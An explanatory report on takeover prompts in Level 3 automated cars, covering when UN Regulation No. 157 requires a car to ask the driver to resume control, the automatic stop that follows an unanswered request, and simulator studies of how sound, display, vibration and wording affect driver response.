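# Takeover prompts near the end of an automated vehicle's operating domain: timing, driver response and the transfer of control

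## What is a takeover prompt, and what does it mean for an operating domain to end?

Some cars can steer and control their own speed, but only under certain conditions. When those conditions are about to end, the driver has to take over or the car has to stop. A takeover prompt is any message from the car about the driver resuming control, such as text on the dashboard, a chime or a vibration in the seat. Some prompts only inform the driver, some recommend taking over, and some require it.

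Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h on a dry afternoon while the person in the driver's seat reads a magazine, as the system's design allows. The exit for home is 2 km ahead, one minute away at that speed. The automation can follow the motorway but cannot drive the slip road or the streets beyond it. Within that minute, the person has to put the magazine down, look up, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and take hold of the wheel.

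### The domain, the driving task and the two levels

The boundary between the motorway and the slip road is a boundary of the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and traffic, under which its makers designed the automation to work. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets outer limits for one type of automation, automated lane keeping systems. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. They may drive at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. A car's actual domain can be much smaller. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, give poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and night-time as examples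 of conditions outside it.

Inside the domain, the automation performs the driving task, which standards call the dynamic driving task. Regulation No. 157's definition covers only the control of the vehicle's forward and sideways movement. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) rulebook for driver assistance, defines control more broadly, to include monitoring the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. The broader definition is more useful here because the two levels of automation at issue differ in whether the driver or the system watches the road.

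Those levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task inside its ODD, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. The driver may therefore read the magazine at Level 3 but not at Level 2. The standards call a driver in this Level 3 role a fallback user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, describes this person as qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. Levels 4 and 5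 do not require a fallback user.

The levels describe who is meant to do what, and are a poor guide to how skilled a system is. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Mercedes-Benz system that drives from starting point to destination through a city, and another that changes lanes, overtakes and takes off-ramps on the motorway. Mercedes classes the city system as Level 2, so the driver must supervise it throughout. The Level 3 car in the example cannot take the off-ramp, yet its driver may read. SAE International defines roles by the design of the system, not by how anyone behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is neglecting the job.

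Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused Level 3, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and a narrow ODD. They count frequent takeover requests among the human problems behind those setbacks. Other manufacturers are preparing to introduce Level 3. General Motors plans to start its eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

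### How a domain ends

In the simplest case, the operating domain ends at a known place. Regulation No. 157 uses the term "planned event" for a situation known in advance, for instance one already known when the driver switches the system on. It gives the example of a motorway exit, which the car has the whole trip to prepare for.

An exit is nevertheless an odd ending, because the motorway carries on. If a driver who is reading never looks up, the automation could drive past the exit, and the result would be a detour. By definition, a planned event requires a takeover request, but the rule on when to issue one concerns planned events that would prevent the system from continuing, and a missed exit does not obviously do that. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took a third approach in their experiment on Dutch roads. Their simulated system followed only the main carriageway, and participants had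 to watch the navigation and take over for exits on their own initiative.

A change in conditions gives less warning. The regulation's "unplanned events" are situations that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a truck. Rain may build up over several kilometres, and the system has to adapt its speed to the weather, so the domain can shrink for a while before it ends, whereas a fallen load ends it at once. Whether an event is planned or unplanned also depends on the information the car has, since roadworks already in its map are, for practical purposes, a known place.

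The remaining endings come from the driver. Under the same regulation, the system must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than one second. The regulation lists the driver's presence with the type of road and the weather as conditions for switching the system on, and the loss of any of them generally triggers a request. One could still argue that the driver's presence is not part of the ODD, since nothing about the road has changed. If the reader in the example switches on the indicator for the exit, that also starts a takeover request.

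A system failure differs from all of these because the automation has lost part of its ability, for example through a dead sensor or a loss of power, even though the circumstances may be ordinary. When a domain ends, the automation still works but the circumstances have moved beyond what it was built for. BSI (2023), the British standards body, lists departure from the ODD separately from mechanical breakdown and automation failure among the reasons why someone or something else has to take over the driving task. The distinction matters for prompts because a working system can normally keep driving competently while it waits for the driver to respond. After a severe failure it may not be able to, and Regulation No. 157 then lets the car begin its emergency stop immediately.

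### Three strengths of prompt

The prompts that a car might issue before any of these endings differ in whether the driver must act and in what the vehicle does if the driver does not.

| Prompt | Possible wording | Must the driver act? | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | "Automated driving ends in 10 km" | No | The system drives on and prompts again later |
| Takeover suggestion | "Exit ahead: take over if you want to leave the motorway" | No | The system drives on, past the exit |
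| Takeover request | "Take over now" | Yes | The warning escalates, and the vehicle then brings itself to a stop |

The stop in the last row is the minimum risk manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out by itself when nobody responds to a takeover request or when a severe failure occurs. Detailed rules govern how long the vehicle must wait before starting the manoeuvre.

The second test is more reliable than the first, because wording and colour can mislead. Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed participants an orange screen for a "non-urgent" request and a red one for an urgent request, loosely following the displays of two commercial Level 3 systems. Before a tunnel, the orange screen came first, and the red one followed if the participant had not taken over. The orange screen was a request, though it might look like a suggestion, because participants had more time to respond but did not have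 the option of staying with the automation.

A takeover prompt can be a suggestion, which the driver may decline, only while the automation still has road ahead that it can handle. A car approaching roadworks it cannot handle may begin with a suggestion, but at some point it has to replace that with a request. At an exit, a suggestion can be enough, because declining it keeps the car on a road it can handle.

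### Overlapping words

"Takeover suggestion" is a working label rather than a standard term. Its closest match in research comes from a classification that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2016, which sorts transitions of control by who initiates them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. In that scheme, a takeover suggestion is an optional transition, initiated by the automation, that would leave the driver in control. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, found that such schemes never caught on widely and that research has concentrated on the mandatory case, in which the driver must resume control within a limited time.

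Researchers mostly call the mandatory prompt a "takeover request". SAE International's term is "request to intervene", and the term in Regulation No. 157 is "transition demand". SAE's term covers both mandatory and optional requests. At Level 3, the user must respond. At Level 4, the user "may" respond, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, and otherwise the system brings the vehicle to a safe condition by itself. A Level 4 request therefore resembles a suggestion, except that the system keeps driving when the driver declines a suggestion.

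Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. Some authors used "takeover" and "handover" interchangeably. The review proposes treating them as two halves of every transition, in which one party hands over control and the other takes it over. "Takeover time" is a worse problem for anyone comparing results. In an influential 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, it meant the advance warning, from the request to the critical event. In a later ISO standard, it means the driver's reaction time, from the request to the first intervention. A "takeover time of seven seconds" could therefore describe a long warning or a slow reaction. It is clearer to use "time budget" for the time between a takeover request and the moment the driver must be in control, and "takeover time" for the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate driving input.

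The person has several names as well. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) notes that on British roads this will be the "user-in-charge", while German law, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, keeps its ordinary word for a driver, *Fahrzeugführer*. The terms are still changing. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, and under a notice from the United Nations (2026) it counts as adopted six months after 30 July unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Guidance drafted alongside it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), separates features that rely on a fallback user from those that do not, without using the SAE levels. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, has asked in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* for the roles of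 "driver" and "fallback user" to be harmonised across legal frameworks.

### The same words at Level 2 and Level 3

The message "Please take over" means different things at Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver is already responsible, and Regulation No 171 states that using the system transfers none of that responsibility. The message is therefore a reminder, and a driver who was paying attention will already have seen, for example, the roadworks ahead. It may also never appear, since the regulation acknowledges that a Level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions and relies on the driver to cover the gap. A Level 3 user who is reading a magazine has neglected nothing, and Regulation No. 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to give back control. At this level the message starts the transfer of control. In the SAE scheme, as FAME summarise it, a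 fallback user becomes a driver on starting to perform the driving task, not when the message appears. Whether legal responsibility moves at the same moment is a separate question. One car may offer both levels, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use, so drivers may be mistaken about what the automation is doing, which is known as mode confusion.

### Why the moment is dangerous

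A driver who looks up from a magazine needs time to rebuild a picture of the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before their visual attention to the road ahead returned to the level of ordinary manual driving. At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in that time. Bazilinskyy's own participants generally kept monitoring the traffic, even though the instructions allowed them to look away. But they were eight professional driving assessors on a short ride, thinking aloud for a researcher, and it would be unwise to expect the same of a commuter who has made the trip a hundred times.

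The timing makes this worse, because some of the conditions that end a domain, such as heavy rain, missing lane markings and a lane closed for roadworks, are hard for people too. A motorway exit in dry weather is a milder case. In each case the driver has to take over when the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, and at that moment may know less about the road than any other driver on it.

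## When must the system prompt, and what must it do if nobody answers?

A Level 3 system must predict when its operating domain will end so that it can call the driver back early enough for a safe handover. It can predict a fixed endpoint on the route minutes ahead, but its sensors detect a load that has just fallen off a truck only a few seconds before the car reaches it. United Nations Regulation No. 157 has a separate timing rule for each case, and in both it requires the car to stop by itself if nobody responds.

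### How a car predicts the end of its domain

Fixed boundaries are easy to predict. The car locates itself on a digital map, measures the distance along the route to the point where it can no longer drive itself, and divides by its speed to get the time remaining. At 130 km/h, a boundary 5 km away is about 2 minutes 20 seconds ahead. The prediction depends on the map being accurate, and last week's map will not show a lane that a road crew closed this morning unless live traffic data adds it.

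The system must rely on its sensors to detect anything missing from the map, so their range limits how early it can warn the driver. The regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m for a system with a top speed of 60 km/h, rising to 150 m for one that can drive at 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 150 m in just over four seconds. Manufacturers can fit sensors with a longer range, but the minimum is based on stopping distance. Above 60 km/h, it assumes braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 m, and the remaining 20 m give the system roughly half a second to react. The required range is therefore enough for the car to stop, but it gives a driver who is reading far too little time to take over.

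Fog, spray and dirt also shorten the sensors' range during a trip. The system must continuously check for failures and confirm that its sensors still perform. The regulation's example is checking whether the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the vehicle started. When the range falls, the system must lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop for a blocked lane. Read from range to speed, the regulation's table gives an idea of the effect, with 90 m corresponding to 100 km/h and 60 m to 80 km/h. The system must also lower its speed on a slippery road because the car needs more distance to stop. In bad weather, a falling range is therefore an early sign that a takeover request may follow.

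Lane markings are harder to predict. A camera can detect that they are missing only once the unmarked stretch is in view, and a short gap looks at first like the beginning of several unmarked kilometres. Requesting a takeover at every gap would interrupt the driver often, but waiting to see whether the markings return leaves the driver less time to take over. The regulation leaves little room for waiting, because it lists missing lane markings as an unplanned event. But the manufacturer declares which types of situation lead to a request, so how long a gap must be to count as "missing" is probably partly a design decision.

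### From the request to the automatic stop

Under the United Nations regulation, when a planned event would prevent the system from continuing, the system must issue the takeover request early enough for the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car's own stop, to bring the car to a standstill before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however little time is left. The same applies to any failure that leaves the system unable to meet the regulation's requirements. A general clause also requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition but does not specify how much.

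The request begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The system must escalate the request within 4 seconds. From then until the request ends, it must include a constant or intermittent vibration unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile, the automation keeps driving. It may slow down for safety, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle is in the way. A system that can change lanes should avoid starting a lane change if it can predict that a request will be due during the manoeuvre, because the driver would then have to take over while the car is between two lanes.

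If the driver does not take over, the system must start the minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. It may do so immediately only if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. A manufacturer may allow more than 10 seconds, and the driver can still take over after the manoeuvre has begun.

Under the regulation, a driver who wants to switch the automation off has to steer, brake or accelerate while holding the steering wheel, or use the off switch while in control of the steering. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is also enough, provided the system confirms that the driver is paying attention. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car but leaves the automation on.

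Once a request has started, it ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts. If heavy rain triggers a request and the rain stops six seconds later, the car will still brake to a halt if the driver keeps reading the magazine. Similarly, if the car issues a formal request at the motorway exit and the driver ignores it, the car has to stop even though it could have continued along the motorway. A manufacturer that wants to leave the exit optional therefore needs some other message.

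These rules belong to the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, and no later change appears to affect the timing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements up to June 2025, on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and the roads on which a system may make regular lane changes. A fifth, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), went forward for a vote in June 2026. It exempts lane keeping systems approved under the broader new regulation on automated driving systems. The next changes, due for a vote in March 2027, concern approval procedures and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

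The broader regulation may matter more in the long run, if it is adopted. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier AUTOCRYPT, suggests that the regulation keeps the same basic arrangement. A system that relies on a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if the person does not respond.

### How much distance an unanswered request needs

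The rule for planned events translates into a distance. Let *v* be the car's speed in metres per second when the request starts, and *a* its deceleration during the stop. If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes evenly to a standstill, it covers

distance = 10*v* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The first term is the distance the car travels while it waits for the driver, and the second is the braking distance. The regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for *a* during the minimum risk manoeuvre. The same figure appears in a proposal for the new global rules on automated driving systems, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The results below use *a* = 4 m/s² and may be off by a metre because of rounding.

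| Speed | Waiting for 10 s | Braking | Total distance | Time to standstill | Required sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s | 150 m |

Even at 130 km/h, the car covers more than two-thirds of the distance during the wait. The total distance is about three and a half times the sensor range the regulation requires at that speed. A car with only the minimum sensor range therefore needs the map, because it could not meet the planned-event rule with its sensors alone.

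In the earlier example, a car was travelling at 120 km/h with a motorway exit 2 km ahead. If the motorway itself ended there, the car would need about 472 m to wait for a response and then stop. The system would have to prompt the driver at the latest when about 14 seconds of driving at full speed remained, after the driver had been reading the magazine for about 46 seconds.

These are minimum distances under simple assumptions, and a careful manufacturer would add to them. Gentler braking at 2 m/s² raises the total at 130 km/h to about 687 m, and each extra second of waiting adds 36 m. Slowing down during the wait reduces the total, to about 396 m if the car loses speed at 1 m/s² from the start of the request.

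In a hypothetical unplanned case, a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead, beyond the minimum sensor range of 150 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 m, so the car has 37 m, or about one second, before it must begin to brake. That is too short for most people to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from an earlier analysis of published studies. Even at 5 m/s², above which the regulation classes any braking as an emergency manoeuvre, the margin is still just under two seconds. If the sensors had only the minimum range, the car would have to brake at about 4.3 m/s² straight away.

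The system therefore has to handle the obstacle without the driver. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate. It still sends the driver a request when it detects the obstacle, but it can stop the car without a response. In this example, the car starts braking one second after the request and brakes for nine seconds, so it comes to rest after about 10 seconds, just when the minimum risk manoeuvre could first have started. The driver is needed for the next step, such as finding a way around the blockage.

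### The minimum risk manoeuvre

At the start of the manoeuvre, the system switches on the hazard lights and makes its warning to the driver more urgent. It then slows the car, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, for instance as a jolt to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure.

While the car is slowing, the system must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most, given the traffic, the weather and any failures. The regulation's examples are an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. If the system cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane, and if it also cannot detect the lane markings, it follows a path that takes account of the surrounding traffic and the road.

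Reaching a hard shoulder usually takes at least one lane change. The system must not start one in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre unless the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one, or waiting would make the vehicle miss the stopping place, for example because the shoulder is about to end. The system must slow the vehicle first if that lowers the risk, for example by matching the speed of traffic in the next lane. During the lane change the indicator replaces the hazard lights, which come back on afterwards.

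The system may also cut in slightly more sharply than usual. It may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² in a regular lane change. When the car is moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder, the gap to that vehicle may shrink to the distance the car travels in half a second, rather than the full second required in a regular lane change. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking.

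Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car cannot move without manual input. The driver cannot use the automation again until the next engine start. This lock prevents the system from setting off again with a driver who has just failed to respond. It probably also discourages drivers from relying on the automatic stop instead of responding to a request.

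### The danger of stopping in a live lane

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that simply stopping may leave an unacceptable level of risk, and that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk". On a motorway, the main danger is the speed of the traffic behind. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which covers what a vehicle should do after such a stop, describes the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place and a motorway traffic lane as usually unsafe. On this view, a car that has stopped in a lane should try to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder. Staying in the lane is less of a problem in a town or on a country road, where the speed difference is smaller.

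Level 3 cars are still too rare to provide useful crash statistics on their automatic stops. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cars in England, where all-lane-running "smart motorways" use the former hard shoulder as a permanent traffic lane. A driver whose car breaks down there may have to stop in a live lane. According to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, the operator National Highways concluded from its data for 2016 to 2020 that no type of motorway did best on every safety measure. However, collisions with a stopped vehicle in a live lane were more likely on motorways without a permanent hard shoulder.

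Crashes involving stopped vehicles kill or seriously injure people at roughly twice the rate on all-lane-running motorways as on conventional ones. The Independent reports that these crashes killed or seriously injured an average of nine people a year on all-lane-running motorways between 2016 and 2020, or 0.19 per hundred million vehicle miles. For 2017 to 2021, Auto Express' *Smart motorways are safer unless your car breaks down* gives a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.10 on conventional motorways. The magazine states its rates per billion miles, which does not fit the newspaper's figure, but the ratio is the same with either unit. IAM RoadSmart, a road safety charity, also found a rate "almost double" that of conventional motorways in the operator's fourth-year report.

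This ratio probably understates how much more dangerous a live lane is than a shoulder, because each rate mixes the two kinds of stop. Some cars on conventional motorways stop in a live lane, and some on all-lane-running motorways reach an emergency area. The absolute numbers are small, however. Traffic Technology Today's *England's National Highways completes key safety upgrades* reports that stopped vehicles account for 4% of motorway collisions and that smart motorways had lower overall rates of death and serious injury than conventional ones between 2018 and 2022.

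National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* reports that new equipment on all-lane-running motorways detects around 1,900 stopped vehicles a month. With nine serious casualties a year, a very rough estimate of the risk is about one serious casualty for every 2,500 stops. The two numbers come from different years, and the equipment may miss some vehicles or report others wrongly, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The equipment also helps traffic officers respond faster, so the risk could be higher on a motorway without it. The risk is small for any one stop, but it would add up quickly if a large fleet of cars stopped in live lanes whenever their drivers ignored a request.

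The original Regulation No. 157 covered driving in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Stopping in the lane is a modest hazard in a jam, because the cars behind are also slow, but it is a serious one at 130 km/h. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes. China's mandatory standard, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires Level 3 systems to be capable of a lane change in the minimum risk manoeuvre, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

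Even if a car can change lanes, there may be no shoulder, or no gap in the traffic to reach it. Changing lanes can also add to the danger if the car is stopping because something has failed. *Automated vehicles* gives the example of a faulty car that swerves into the left lane (the fast lane where traffic keeps right) and stops there, in an even worse position. The regulation therefore permits lane changes during the manoeuvre only if they minimise the risk.

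For a planned event, the manufacturer can also choose where the car will stop if the driver does not respond. The formula above gives the latest point for the request. If an unanswered request at that point would leave the car stopped on a bridge without a shoulder, the system can make the request a kilometre earlier and stop the car in an emergency area before the bridge.

### Prompting early or late

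Regulation No. 157 sets the latest moment for a planned request but not the earliest. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and describe the effect of the time budget as an inverted U. Results improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time. When they have too much, the safety gains level off and they may mistake the request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they do not respond. The curve is qualitative, so manufacturers cannot use it to determine the best time budget.

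Drivers in the study by Pipkorn and colleagues needed 15 seconds or more to refocus on the road, which is a good reason to wait longer than 10 seconds before beginning the stop when the boundary is on the map. Waiting 15 seconds raises the lead distance at 130 km/h from 524 m to about 705 m and shortens automated driving by only five seconds. Liang and colleagues also point out that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average will be too short for a considerable number of drivers. They propose an adaptive budget, in which the system predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation and adds a buffer. They consider the idea promising but say it needs further study.

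Prompting early has more drawbacks when the end of the domain is uncertain. Rain 3 km ahead may have stopped by the time the car arrives, and a driver who takes over unnecessarily loses the main benefit of the system and may trust the next request less. A driver who correctly guesses that the rain has passed, and therefore does nothing, is even worse off, because the car will stop anyway. Long requests are also unpleasant, because the vibration has to start by the fourth second and last until the end. A one-minute request would mean at least 56 seconds of vibration.

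An early notice avoids most of these drawbacks because it doesn't commit the driver or the car to anything. On a mapped route, it makes sense to give this notice a few minutes before the domain ends, then follow it with a request that leaves more than the minimum time. In worsening weather, the car can slow down before it requests a takeover. Slowing from 130 to 100 km/h cuts the distance needed for an unanswered request by 150 m and may keep the car inside its domain. Timing is difficult when heavy rain could end the domain in one minute or in ten. The manufacturer then has to decide how many needless takeovers to accept for each motorway stop avoided, and Regulation No. 157 does not set a figure for that.

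## How should a takeover prompt be presented?

A takeover prompt has to get the attention of a driver who is busy with something else and make clear what the driver should do. The manufacturer must decide which senses to address, how urgent the prompt should seem, what information to include and whether to deliver it all at once or in stages. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but mostly in driving simulators with a few dozen participants, so small differences in results are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

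### Sound, display and vibration

A driver who is reading can easily miss a message on the dashboard. A sound reaches the driver whichever way they are facing, and a vibrating seat still works when loud music drowns out the sound. Most designs therefore combine two or three of these signals.

Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, compared four combinations of display, sound and vibration. Thirty people watched a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove them through a city at 50 km/h. Four times, an obstacle such as a pedestrian on a crossing or a crashed car blocked the car's path, and a different combination began seven seconds before the car would have hit it. The display was a red pop-up window that grew larger after two seconds, the sound was a recorded voice, and the vibration came from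 a cushion on the backrest. A takeover was successful if the participant gripped the wheel, braked and did not hit anything.

| Prompt | Failed takeovers | Mean time to react | Mean time to complete the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, voice and vibration | 1 of 29 | 1.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Display and voice | 2 of 28 | 1.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Voice and vibration | 2 of 29 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| Display and vibration | 8 of 28 | 2.8 s | 6.3 s |

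The three combinations with a voice did about equally well. Without the voice, more than a quarter of the takeovers failed, and drivers needed on average 6.3 of the seven seconds available. The voice also told drivers to take over immediately, so this does not prove that sound is better than vibration. A driver who only felt the backrest shake had to look at the display to find out why. Comparing vibration with a plain tone would have been fairer.

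The result still matters for regulation because a manufacturer could meet UN Regulation No. 157's minimum with a display and a vibrating seat, the combination that failed most often in this experiment.

The position of the display also matters. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, had 29 people type city names or search for a letter on a tablet, then showed them a takeover icon seven seconds before a collision. The icon appeared either on a simulated head-up display, which puts information in the driver's line of sight on the windscreen, or on a second tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. Of 232 requests, participants missed 15 on the tablet and three on the head-up display. When they did respond, their response times on the two displays differed by only about 0.2 seconds, so the main benefit of the head-up display was that people noticed it more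 often. One group of participants, whose gaze rested longer on the typing or searching, accounted for 14 of the 18 misses.

Gomaa and colleagues recommend an adaptive system that would, for example, use the lower display for hazardous events in simple surroundings, but this conflicts with their own results. With each missed request counted as a seven-second response, the head-up display shortened reaction times by about 0.75 seconds in the simpler environment and made no significant difference in the more demanding one. Until someone resolves this conflict, it seems safer to put the icon where drivers will look when they raise their heads, and to add a sound for those who don't look up.

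### How urgent should it seem?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more urgent prompts make drivers respond faster. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) summarises several of them. Politis and colleagues got faster transitions with more urgent prompts. Roche and Brandenburg found that matching the urgency of the sound to the urgency of the situation did not shorten takeover times, and that very urgent requests slowed drivers down. Road curvature may explain part of the difference. In a study by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues, cited by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers responded quickly to requests on straight roads, but on curves they responded more slowly to urgent cues than to non-urgent ones.

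Drivers who respond quickly can also respond roughly. Wang and colleagues report that drivers braked harder after a voice with vibration than after a voice with a display, and suggest that vibration makes people feel they must act at once. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The test statistic they give for braking (F = 0.661) is far too small for the reported significance level (p = 0.011), and drivers braked most gently when the prompt combined voice, display and vibration.

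El Jouhri and colleagues found that red ambient lighting conveyed more urgency and was associated with shorter reaction times, but did not improve the takeover itself and may have distracted drivers, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025).

The better argument for restraint is that drivers may learn over time to disregard urgent warnings. Forster, Naujoks and colleagues, in *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, cite earlier work in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply with urgent warnings that combined sound and display. Less urgent, purely visual warnings did not have this effect. If a car uses the same alarm for an optional motorway exit and a lane closure that requires the driver to take over, drivers who often skip exits will probably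 respond less reliably to the closure. A takeover suggestion should therefore look and sound clearly milder than a takeover request.

### What should it say?

A tone alerts the driver that something needs attention, while speech can also explain what it is and what to do. Forster and colleagues tested this with 17 drivers who read a magazine while a simulated car drove at 130 km/h towards a stretch with confusing yellow and white lane markings. Each driver made the trip once with warning tones alone and once with the same tones plus a woman's voice announcing, in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon." A head-up display showed the same information both times. The drivers had 20 seconds before the car reached the markings.

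Drivers looked up after about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds with or without the voice, but they acted sooner with it. They had a hand on the wheel after 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds with tones alone, and had put the magazine away after 6.1 seconds rather than 9.1. The tone was enough to attract their attention, and the words seem to have saved them time working out what the display meant. Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the voice, and the other thought it would become annoying if it came too often.

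The whole advantage came from drivers who heard the tones on their first trip and the voice on their second. Those who began with the voice were about as quick when they later heard only tones, presumably because they had already learned what the tones meant. Speech may therefore matter most for a prompt the driver has never heard before or hears only once a year. The announcement also took 3.5 seconds, which is harmless when the driver has 20 seconds to take over but is half the available time when the driver has seven. Colley and colleagues mention an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for the warning sound to finish before taking over and crashed in the simulation as a result.

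In an online study with 225 people, Colley and colleagues tested how much detail a takeover request should include. Participants watched a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks, with a takeover request 11 seconds before the end. The simplest version contained only an instruction to take over and a countdown. The next version added the reason. A third added the distance, the speed limit and the position of other vehicles, and the most detailed one also highlighted objects in the road scene. Each version came with and without speech, making eight groups, and a ninth group saw no request. Participants then answered four questions about the number of workers, the speed limit, the colour of the car in front and whether they had overtaken a truck.

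Participants remembered little beyond what the display had shown them. When it gave the speed limit, 16 of 25 participants in one group answered the question about it correctly, compared with two of 25 who had seen only the reason for the request. Groups that received a request alone, or a request with a reason, averaged 1.1 to 1.2 correct answers out of four. Groups that received the most detailed request averaged 1.7 to 1.8, but the group that received no request also averaged 1.7.

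That last figure does not show that giving no request works as well as giving one, because Colley and colleagues had told everyone to watch the whole trip attentively, so the group without a request was not distracted. A driver who was reading would have missed the roadworks. But the figure does suggest that a prompt competes with the road for attention, and that naming the cause tells drivers very little of what they need to know about the situation. In a study by Walch and colleagues, also cited there, drivers who saw the word "Fog" before a request felt more comfortable and took longer to take over.

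A request with little time left should probably be a short instruction, with the reason on the head-up display for drivers who want it. A suggestion must include the reason, because a driver who doesn't know that the exit is the issue cannot sensibly decide whether to take over.

### From early notice to request

When a boundary is known minutes ahead, the car can give an early notice before it requests a takeover. Holländer and Pfleging, in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, compared two such notices with no notice before a motorway exit. Their 24 participants corrected an email, chatted or watched a video, on either a phone or a tablet in the centre console, while the car drove itself for about 90 seconds. The same screen showed a bar that shrank as the exit approached, a countdown in seconds, or no notice. The car then requested the takeover with a message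 on the head-up display and a series of beeps that grew louder over ten seconds.

Eighteen participants preferred the bar, five the countdown and one no notice. Several said that they could follow the bar out of the corner of their eye and prepare, whereas four ignored the countdown and two felt pressured by it. The bar also received significantly higher usability ratings than the countdown or no notice. The notices had no significant effect on response time. Holländer and Pfleging conclude that the notices improved driving after the takeover, but their statistical test showed no such effect. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because its 72 drives were spread over 18 combinations of notice, task and device.

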